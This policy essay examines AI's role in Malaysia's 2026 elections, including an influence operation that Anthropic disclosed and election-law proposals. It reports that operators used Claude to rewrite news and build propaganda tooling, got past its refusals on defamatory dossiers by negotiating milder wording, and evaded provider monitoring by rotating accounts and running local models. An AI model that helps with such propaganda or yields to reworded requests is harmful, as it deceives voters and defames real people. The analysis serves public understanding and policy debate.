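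The operators also ran an invented news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, whose web address dated from 10 May 2026. Their software collected genuine Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published it under made-up bylines. The site also ran articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without attribution, as if they were independent Malaysian journalism.

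The operators also built dossiers that imitated intelligence reports and made false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude found nothing in its research to corroborate claims about the people named. It refused some requests and identified one document as material for political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and continued building the dossiers.

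The operation seems to have reached very few real people. Anthropic rated it Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far such campaigns spread. The operators had assets on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that their content had spread into authentic communities. One dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but the operators' own tools produced those numbers and Anthropic could not verify them. Artificial views also provide no information about voters. There is no evidence that the operation affected an election.

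The targeting system also deserves some scepticism. An operator could use it to learn which fears to exploit in a given constituency, but can't direct a fake account's posts on X to phones there. In 2024, Jalli and Wihardja predicted advertisements tailored to individual voters and chatbots that converse with them one at a time, but Anthropic described neither.

BBS denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" in a statement on 11 September. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company was investigating whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without permission. BBS promised to file a criminal complaint against those responsible once it had initial findings.

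Anthropic did not name a client. The views for Anwar and the dossier on an opposition politician would suit a customer who supported the government, or a vendor trying to win government business by showing what it could do. The operators had pursued a contract with the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates online content, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got it. Nothing published so far shows that Anwar or his party asked for any of this.

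The youth wing of the MCA, a Chinese-based party in BN, called the operation a threat to Malaysia. According to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026), MCA Youth and BN wanted a joint investigation and stronger laws, and the MCMC began a review. Two months later, the communications ministry told parliament in a written reply that the MCMC was still seeking information from Anthropic. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), which carried a report from the news agency AFP, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed when the operation began or how long it lasted. It is therefore unclear whether the operation was active during the Johor campaign in July.

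The case supports Jalli's claims about volume, targeting and fake personas. It offers less support on languages, because Anthropic did not describe parallel Malay, Mandarin and Tamil versions, and it did not mention deepfakes of leaders. Claude rewrote news, but it also wrote the software for the targeting system, the account network and the dashboards, a use of AI that Jalli's account mostly leaves out. Programmers cost more than people who write comments, and an operation that would once have needed several programmers may now need only one or two.

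### AI in the Johor and Melaka campaigns

Most of the AI content that Malaysian voters saw in 2026 probably came from simpler efforts. During the Johor campaign, The Star's *AI hits the campaign trail* (2026) reported heavy use of AI for election posters and memes. One interviewee said that it helped parties to "reduce costs and save time", which is Jalli's argument about production applied to a harmless use.

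Whether such material is a problem depends on what its creators hide. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering. Obvious uses include flattering cartoons of a smiling candidate and crude, hostile parodies. If a candidate approves an AI dub of a speech into another language, the portrayal is flattering, but viewers may not realise that AI was involved. Daepp and colleagues reserve "deepfake" for hostile portrayals in which the use of AI is hidden.

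By this standard, a party's AI-generated poster is ordinary advertising, and an AI-generated meme that mocks an opponent is a long-standing form of campaigning. Neither belongs in a count of deceptive operations, but a realistic image of something that never happened would, whoever published it.

The evidence from Melaka is more worrying but less specific. On the eve of the vote in November, The Star's *Election deepfakes now ‘dangerously accessible’, says cyber consumer group* (2026) reported that AI videos of politicians were spreading on social media. The Malaysia Cyber Consumer Association said that a smartphone and 15 seconds of audio were enough to make a convincing fake of a candidate. This is good evidence that almost anyone can now attempt impersonation, but it doesn't show how many of the videos were meant to deceive or how many people they fooled.

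### The "deepfake election" that did not happen

Evidence from elsewhere is somewhat reassuring. In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, Van Damme (2025) reviewed the elections of 2024 and 2025 for CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups, and concluded that the feared "deepfake election" had not happened. People used generative AI mostly for entertainment, satire and efficiency. "Cheapfakes", which are made with simple methods such as cropping a photo or splicing a video, remained more common in parts of the Global South.

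Daepp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. They found that people did not use AI mainly to deceive. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and partly to protect their reputations. One political consultant deliberately made an image cartoonish and said people who understood its message did not care whether it was real.

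In Taiwan, people monitoring propaganda worried more about distortion, in which a flood of posts makes one story look dominant and crowds out others. AI helped operators do this by letting them work in more languages, turn text into video and avoid detection more easily.

One weakness of the study is its choice of interviewees. The researchers interviewed creators only in India, and people who make political content for a living have good reason to describe their work as harmless. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others on the receiving end, who can see the posts but must guess at the methods. Still, the creators spoke frankly about evading detection, even though it reflects badly on them.

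These findings don't refute Jalli's narrower claim. Van Damme's conclusion is about deepfakes, which the CIVICUS report limits to audio, images and video. Jalli's argument about four languages also applies to text, and producing text more efficiently is the kind of gain that Daepp and colleagues describe. The findings do count against the more dramatic warning that convincing fakes will sway elections on a large scale. Jalli came close to that warning in early 2024, when she and Sagun-Trajano wrote of an anticipated surge in disinformation. Van Damme's conclusion also may not hold for later elections, because it covers only those up to 2025 and the tools have kept improving.

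The best example of the cost argument comes from Bangladesh, where Anthropic found one person using a custom program and 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. This person produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, meant for livestreams aimed at rural viewers.

But content that is easy to produce still needs an audience. Most of the content Anthropic found in its influence cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and the operations with the widest reach were those broadcast by state media. The low engagement is partly because Anthropic often catches operations early, but it also suggests that distribution is now a bigger obstacle than writing. In Malaysia, distribution may be easier on TikTok, where PN's small fan accounts did well in 2022, than on X.

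### Are AI operations harder to trace?

Generative AI probably makes these operations harder for outside researchers to detect. Repetitive wording helped Malaysiakini find the 263 accounts, and a language model can remove that clue by writing every comment differently. Daepp and colleagues call this "AIPasta", after "copypasta", internet slang for text that is repeatedly copied and pasted. An Indian influencer told them that it was important to vary captions because fact-checkers notice repetition. Daepp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake AIPasta than copied text for a genuine consensus.

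But wording is only one clue. Timing also helped expose the accounts on Anwar's page. Anthropic exposed another network, of about 70 fake news sites, after they published almost identical articles within three minutes. The sites shared hosting, and Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency. The operators had used AI to vary each article's tone for different audiences, but had not disguised the shared timing or hosting. A more careful operator could disguise those too.

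In the Malaysian case, the AI provider itself discovered the operation. A social media platform usually sees propaganda once it is in circulation, but Anthropic could see the operators design the targeting system, argue over wording and pursue a contract. Few outsiders get such evidence about a cybertrooper team. Operators who rely on a commercial AI model also create a new set of records, held by a company that may be looking for abuse.

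Operators can get around this by disguising their location, rotating accounts or buying access through a third party, and Anthropic has seen them do all three. They can also run an openly available model on their own computers, where no provider monitors its use. Anthropic cannot see what happens to content after it leaves its service, so it depends on other researchers to find out.

Outsiders also have to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. Anthropic published technical details that others can check, such as web domains and the names of fake accounts, but not the customer records that would settle the dispute with BBS. Readers were in a similar position in 2022, when Meta linked a network to the Malaysian police and the police denied it. Even if Anthropic is right about the company in Istanbul, the public doesn't know who, if anyone, was paying.

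The claim that AI makes operations harder to trace is plausible but unproven. In the one well-documented Malaysian case, the use of AI helped expose the operation. That case can't settle the question, because operations that stayed hidden would not appear in any report.

### Denying a real recording

The possibility of deepfakes also helps politicians dismiss genuine recordings. A recording used to be strong evidence because a convincing fake was difficult to make. Once people know that fakes are easy to make, a politician caught on tape can say that AI produced the recording, and supporters have a plausible reason to agree. This effect, known as the "liar's dividend", works even if nobody has made a fake.

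Khoo, in *Political Deepfakes and the Fragility of Authority in Malaysia*, traced the problem to 2019, when a video circulated that allegedly showed the minister Azmin Ali in a sexual encounter with another man. Azmin denied it. Forensic specialists examined the footage, but their findings did little to end the political argument. The case shows that technical analysis may fail to settle a dispute once each side has a political interest in the answer. It doesn't show that a politician avoided the consequences of a real recording by denying it, because people never agreed on what the video showed.

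Generative AI makes such denials more believable. In September 2025 blackmailers demanded US$100,000 from Malaysian MPs and senators and threatened to release AI-made sexual videos of them. Every publicised case of this kind makes it easier for the next politician to claim that a genuine recording is fake, and so does Anwar's official AI double, which looks and sounds like him. Khoo describes what could happen and gives no confirmed Malaysian example of a genuine recording dismissed as AI. But in a two-week campaign, a politician who tried this would only need the doubt to last until polling day.

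## The election rules Jalli proposes

Jalli's case for new election rules begins with PMX AI, a chatbot that imitates Anwar. Anwar announced it on 18 July 2026 in a superhero-themed video on his official social media accounts, according to SAYS's *You Can Now Chat With PMX AI On WhatsApp. Here's His Number*. "PMX" refers to Malaysia's tenth prime minister, and "AI" also matches Anwar's initials.

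### A chatbot for citizens and voters

Zetrix AI, a Malaysian company formerly called MyEG, trained PMX AI on Anwar's speeches, writings and policy record. People can ask it on WhatsApp about government policy, the economy or their rights, and it helps them navigate government services. Jalli notes in Fulcrum that it also gathers voters' sentiment.

Jalli argues that PMX AI blurs the line between public service and party messaging, in a country with no election-specific rules on AI-generated content. Zetrix built the chatbot as an initiative of PKR, Anwar's party, so someone who asks it about a government service is using a party's product. The Next Web's *Malaysia's PM is sending an autonomous AI double out to serve citizens* (2026) attributed the release to Anwar's government, while SAYS's *PM To Launch AI Avatar That Answers Questions & Renew Documents* credited PKR.

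It is also unclear what happens to the conversations. Wong (2026), in *PMX AI goes offline a day after launch*, reported that the chatbot referred privacy questions to a company called Avatar.inc and could not confirm how long the company kept chats or when third parties could read them. A party could learn a lot from thousands of voters' complaints, though there is no published evidence so far that PKR has used the chats this way.

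The launch was clumsy as propaganda. One user got the chatbot to answer "No" when asked whether people should vote for Anwar again, and it was offline by the evening of 19 July. The official reason was upgrades. Wong still found its answers on government policy fairly accurate.

### What the laws leave out

Jalli argues that Malaysia's laws deal with online harm and cybercrime in general and don't provide a rulebook for elections. None of the five laws and bills she discusses makes clear whether a party can circulate an AI-generated video of its own leader, whether an AI-generated smear needs a label, or whether the Election Commission or the MCMC decides if a clip that goes viral in the last 48 hours before an election misleads voters.

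| Law or bill | Position in early December 2026 | Gap during a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Allows action once unlawful content has appeared |
| Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | In force, with recent amendments | Same |
| Cybercrimes Bill 2026 | Through both houses; enforcement expected in early 2027 | Prosecutors must prove criminal intent |
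| AI Governance Bill | Not yet before parliament; expected in early 2027 | Duties for AI developers and deployers, but no election rules |
| Election Offences Act 1954 | In force | No express mention of AI-generated content |

Platforms already remove deepfakes at the MCMC's request. They took down 713 deepfakes of party leaders, about 35 a month, between 1 January 2025 and 15 September 2026, according to Berita Harian's *713 kandungan imej deepfake babit pemimpin parti politik M'sia diturunkan penyedia khidmat* (2026). The total does not show how long each one stayed up, which in a two-week campaign matters more than the number removed.

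The Cybercrimes Bill comes closest to a law against political deepfakes. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026) describes an offence of distributing realistic audio or video, made or altered by computer, with intent to commit or facilitate a crime. The maximum penalty is a fine of RM500,000, seven years in prison or both. The law firm's example is a deepfake of a politician meant to incite unrest or manipulate markets.

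A deepfake meant only to take votes from a candidate would be harder to prosecute, because prosecutors would have to show which crime its maker had in mind. Jalli writes that they must also prove consequences, although the firm's summary of this offence mentions only intent. The offence covers only audio and video, so it would not apply to large numbers of AI-written comments.

Both houses of parliament had passed the bill by 20 July. Azmi & Associates' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* noted that it still needed royal assent and a start date. In October, the Home Ministry expected enforcement to begin in early 2027, according to The Star's *Cybercrime Act to be enforced in early 2027, says Home Ministry* (2026).

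The AI Governance Bill is further behind. In November 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, called it nearly complete, but Jalli points out that it was still at the pre-drafting stage when public consultation opened on 10 July 2026. Gobind now expects to table it early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

Gobind's descriptions of the bill overlap with Jalli's concerns. On 28 October he told parliament that it would focus on impersonation and on false information that is hard to detect and hard to hold anyone accountable for, as Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reported. In November he also described a system for reporting AI incidents. But he named the health ministry and the women, family and community development ministry as partners for this work, and did not name the Election Commission (Xinhua's *Malaysia considering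 measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026)). Jalli's warning that GE16 could arrive before the new framework has been tested still looks sound.

### The July 2026 proposals

Jalli's answer is to regulate AI in campaigns now and not wait for a general AI law.

**Disclosure.** The Election Commission and the MCMC would jointly require campaigns to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated material. Jalli wants the rule to stop voters from being misled about an item's source, authenticity or value as evidence, without policing every meme, parody or routine edit. By that standard, campaigns would have to label a realistic fake but not an obvious cartoon. An AI dub of a genuine speech is harder to classify because it puts the candidate's own words in an artificial voice.

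PMX AI would satisfy a rule that only required disclosing the use of AI, because it introduced itself to users as an AI and added, "I am not the man himself". A label that also named PKR as the source would better address Jalli's complaint, but it wouldn't determine what the party may do with users' conversations.

Jalli wants to strengthen the Election Commission's oversight powers and have it work with the MCMC. This division makes sense, since the Election Commission runs elections and the MCMC already deals with platforms. But Jalli does not specify which agency decides if they disagree, so the question about the last 48 hours remains open.

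Jalli proposes a **reporting channel** where voters and parties could flag suspected deepfakes during the campaign, especially in its final days. The channel would preserve the content and its metadata (such as a file's creation date) and trigger immediate action by the platform or a later investigation. The two agencies, platforms, civil-society fact-checkers and parties would coordinate emergency labels, public clarifications and checks on where a clip came from.

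**Penalties for malicious impersonation.** Jalli asks Malaysia to examine whether the Election Offences Act should cover deepfakes that misrepresent opponents or falsely promote candidates. It is currently unclear whether such a deepfake can lead to proceedings for electoral misconduct. Although Jalli does not make this connection, an amendment might also make the Cybercrimes Bill more useful. If malicious impersonation became an election crime, prosecutors could more easily identify the crime that a deepfake's maker intended.

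Jalli suggests shared ASEAN protocols so that Southeast Asian countries, which face the same platforms, tools and foreign operators, don't start from scratch at each election. The proposal is sensible but limited. Regional protocols could have helped Malaysia's neighbours recognise the operation that Anthropic linked to a company in Istanbul, but they could not have compelled anyone in Turkey to cooperate.

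### A fake clip 48 hours before polling

Suppose polls open on a Saturday morning. On the Thursday morning before, a video appears on TikTok that falsely shows a candidate promising to abolish the Bumiputera's special position.

Today the candidate would probably complain to TikTok, the MCMC and the police. The MCMC could ask TikTok to remove the video, but the Election Commission's role is unclear. Once the Cybercrimes Bill takes effect, authorised officers will also be able to order platforms to remove content to prevent cybercrime. According to Bernama's *Dewan Rakyat Approves Cybercrimes Bill 2026*, the police will lead investigations, but they are unlikely to finish one by Saturday.

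Jalli lists the tasks for the new mechanism but does not put them in order or assign each one. A workable sequence might be:

1. A voter or the candidate's party reports the clip.
2. Staff save the clip and its metadata in case the uploader deletes it.
3. Fact-checkers and TikTok look for the original footage and the first account to post it.
4. The Election Commission and the MCMC decide whether the clip threatens to mislead voters.
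5. TikTok labels or removes it, along with any copies it can find.
6. The Election Commission publishes a clarification, and investigators look for the maker after the vote.

If reporting, checking, the official decision and TikTok's response each took six hours, the label would appear on Friday morning. People would have watched the unlabelled clip for a day, and one day would remain for the correction to reach them.

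Several of these steps could take longer. A clip that starts in private WhatsApp groups may circulate for hours before anyone reports it. Checking the clip is also difficult, because the candidate's denial proves little. The two agencies might disagree, and a rival party involved in the coordination would have a reason to slow it down.

An immediate label such as "authenticity disputed" would save time but would also let any politician cast doubt on a genuine recording by filing a report. Jalli sets no deadlines and does not discuss this trade-off. The agencies would need to agree on deadlines and on how to handle the trade-off before the campaign, because they would have no time to negotiate on the Thursday.

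### Fact-checkers that avoid politics

The mechanism also depends on fact-checkers, but Malaysia's leading ones do not check political content. Sebenarnya.my and MyCheck both said so when contacted, according to Jalli and Jamaluddin. Most smaller projects work only around general elections.

JomCheck, an alliance of academics, media and civil-society groups founded in 2022, checked claims during GE15 but struggled to attract attention on social media. It also depends on grants. One of its main founders is the National University of Malaysia, a public institution whose staff must not make public statements that could embarrass the government. A fact-checker there might break that rule by publishing a finding that a minister had said something false.

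Jalli and Jamaluddin therefore proposed an independent body that would work all year, checking candidates' statements and social media posts. It would have no ties to the state or any party but would work with the Election Commission. That is awkward because the commission is a state body and false claims about elections often concern its work, such as the unsupported rumours of "undi hantu", or ghost voting, that Jalli and Jamaluddin mention. A fact-checker that relied on the commission might struggle to convince people who already distrusted the count.

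Their other proposals from 2024 cover a wider field:

- **Checking tools for local languages.** Local start-ups would build AI tools that understand Malaysian languages and dialects, with grants structured to prevent political interference. Jalli and Jamaluddin accept that people must still judge which sources are reliable.
- **Limits on voter data.** The Election Commission would restrict the use of personal data to target political messages. Violators would face penalties under the Personal Data Protection Act of up to RM1 million, three years in prison or both. This comes closer than disclosure to the problem of PMX AI's conversations.
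- **Duties for platforms.** Social media companies would publish their moderation policies and explain removals and suspensions in detail. In 2023 Jalli and Idris had also suggested that TikTok give users shopping points for reporting misinformation, if moderators confirmed it. They warned that a ban on TikTok could infringe free speech.
- **Media literacy.** Schools and universities would teach it, and libraries and community centres would offer workshops for older adults. This may be worthwhile, but it can't do much before GE16.

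### Who controls the labels?

Malaysians have good reason to be wary of government efforts to protect them from false information. In *AI, disinformation, and democracy in Malaysia*, Jalli (2025) recalls the Anti-Fake News Act 2018 and a 2021 emergency ordinance. Both had broad definitions, and their political use raised serious concerns about free expression. Malaysia repealed both, but Jalli argues that similar problems persist under older laws such as the Sedition Act.

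In 2024, Meta removed posts by Anwar about the assassination of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh. The company apologised and restored them after the communications minister and members of the Prime Minister's Office met its representatives. Jalli and Jamaluddin use the dispute mainly to argue that platforms can respond quickly, and contrast it with a defamation case that a former health minister filed against Najib in 2021, which was due for trial only in June 2024. The dispute also illustrates the danger, because a government that can get its own posts restored within days may also be able to get an opponent's posts removed.

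Jalli responds by keeping the rules narrow. The 2024 paper proposes moderation rules that target specific harms defined by law and preserve diverse viewpoints, and the rules proposed in the 2026 article do not restrict parody. These limits are good in principle, but neither proposal includes an appeal process for someone whose genuine video is wrongly labelled. Even a successful appeal might come too late in the last two days of a campaign.

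MPs debating the Cybercrimes Bill raised the same worry and asked for a clearer definition of AI-generated content to protect satire, art and political criticism, Bernama reported. ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, joined CIJ and the Sinar Project in criticising the bill's lack of human rights safeguards.

The bodies that would enforce these rules may not be independent of the government. The communications ministry answers for the MCMC in parliament, and the National Cyber Security Agency, which will oversee the new cybercrime law, sits within the Prime Minister's Department. At GE16 these bodies might have to judge deepfakes of the prime minister's rivals, or material his own party made. Kamaludin (2026), in *Manipulasi AI dalam politik, UMNO mahu penguatkuasaan tanpa pilih kasih*, reported in September that UMNO, a party in Anwar's federal government, wanted enforcement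 against AI manipulation to be free of favouritism.

Jalli would spread the work among several bodies, including civil-society fact-checkers and the parties themselves. This would make it harder for one agency to quietly abuse the process, but it would also slow decisions. Jalli's 2025 paper describes agencies' overlapping mandates as a problem, and a joint mechanism could add to the overlap unless it had a clear chain of command.

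A labelling rule would mainly bind parties that campaign under their own names, because a cybertrooper who hides the client's identity will not disclose that a video is fake. The rule would still be useful for those parties, since one caught publishing an unlabelled fake could no longer claim that no rule applied. For anonymous operators, Jalli relies on the reporting channel and on penalties, but penalties require an identified culprit, and investigators of Malaysian operations have rarely been able to identify one. Labels could even help deceivers a little if voters came to assume that unlabelled content was real.

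### The Philippine precedent and the state elections

The Philippines offers the best available test of these ideas. For the 2025 elections, its Commission on Elections issued Resolution No. 11064, which required campaigns to disclose their use of AI and sought to address deepfakes, fake accounts and bots. Jalli acknowledges that enforcement was imperfect and that civil-society groups raised concerns about free speech and registration requirements. The registration concern matters for Malaysia too, because a registration rule that covered ordinary supporters could discourage them from posting, while operators of fake accounts would not register.

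Jalli calls the Philippine experience "a tested template", which is a little generous. The Philippines showed that an election commission can adopt AI rules for a particular election without waiting for a general AI law. But Jalli gives no figures for how many campaigns complied, how many offenders the commission punished or how quickly it dealt with fakes. The resolution is still a useful draft for Malaysia to adapt, but without those figures it isn't evidence that disclosure reduces deception.

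In June, Harris Zainul (2026) advised Malaysia in *Preparing for election campaigns in the age of AI* to watch how campaigns used AI in the Johor and Negeri Sembilan elections and to refine its responses before the general election. Jalli, whose article was published after the Johor vote, is more urgent and asks for rules before the next campaign begins.

The two approaches are more compatible now than in July, because three states have voted since Zainul wrote. Voters would probably have learned to ignore labels if a rule had required one on every AI-made poster and meme in Johor, which supports Jalli's narrower version. If Anwar keeps to a date around 31 August 2027, the Election Commission has about nine months to write instructions for parties and rehearse the 48-hour procedure with the MCMC and the platforms. Penalties under the Election Offences Act would probably take longer, because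 parliament would have to amend it.
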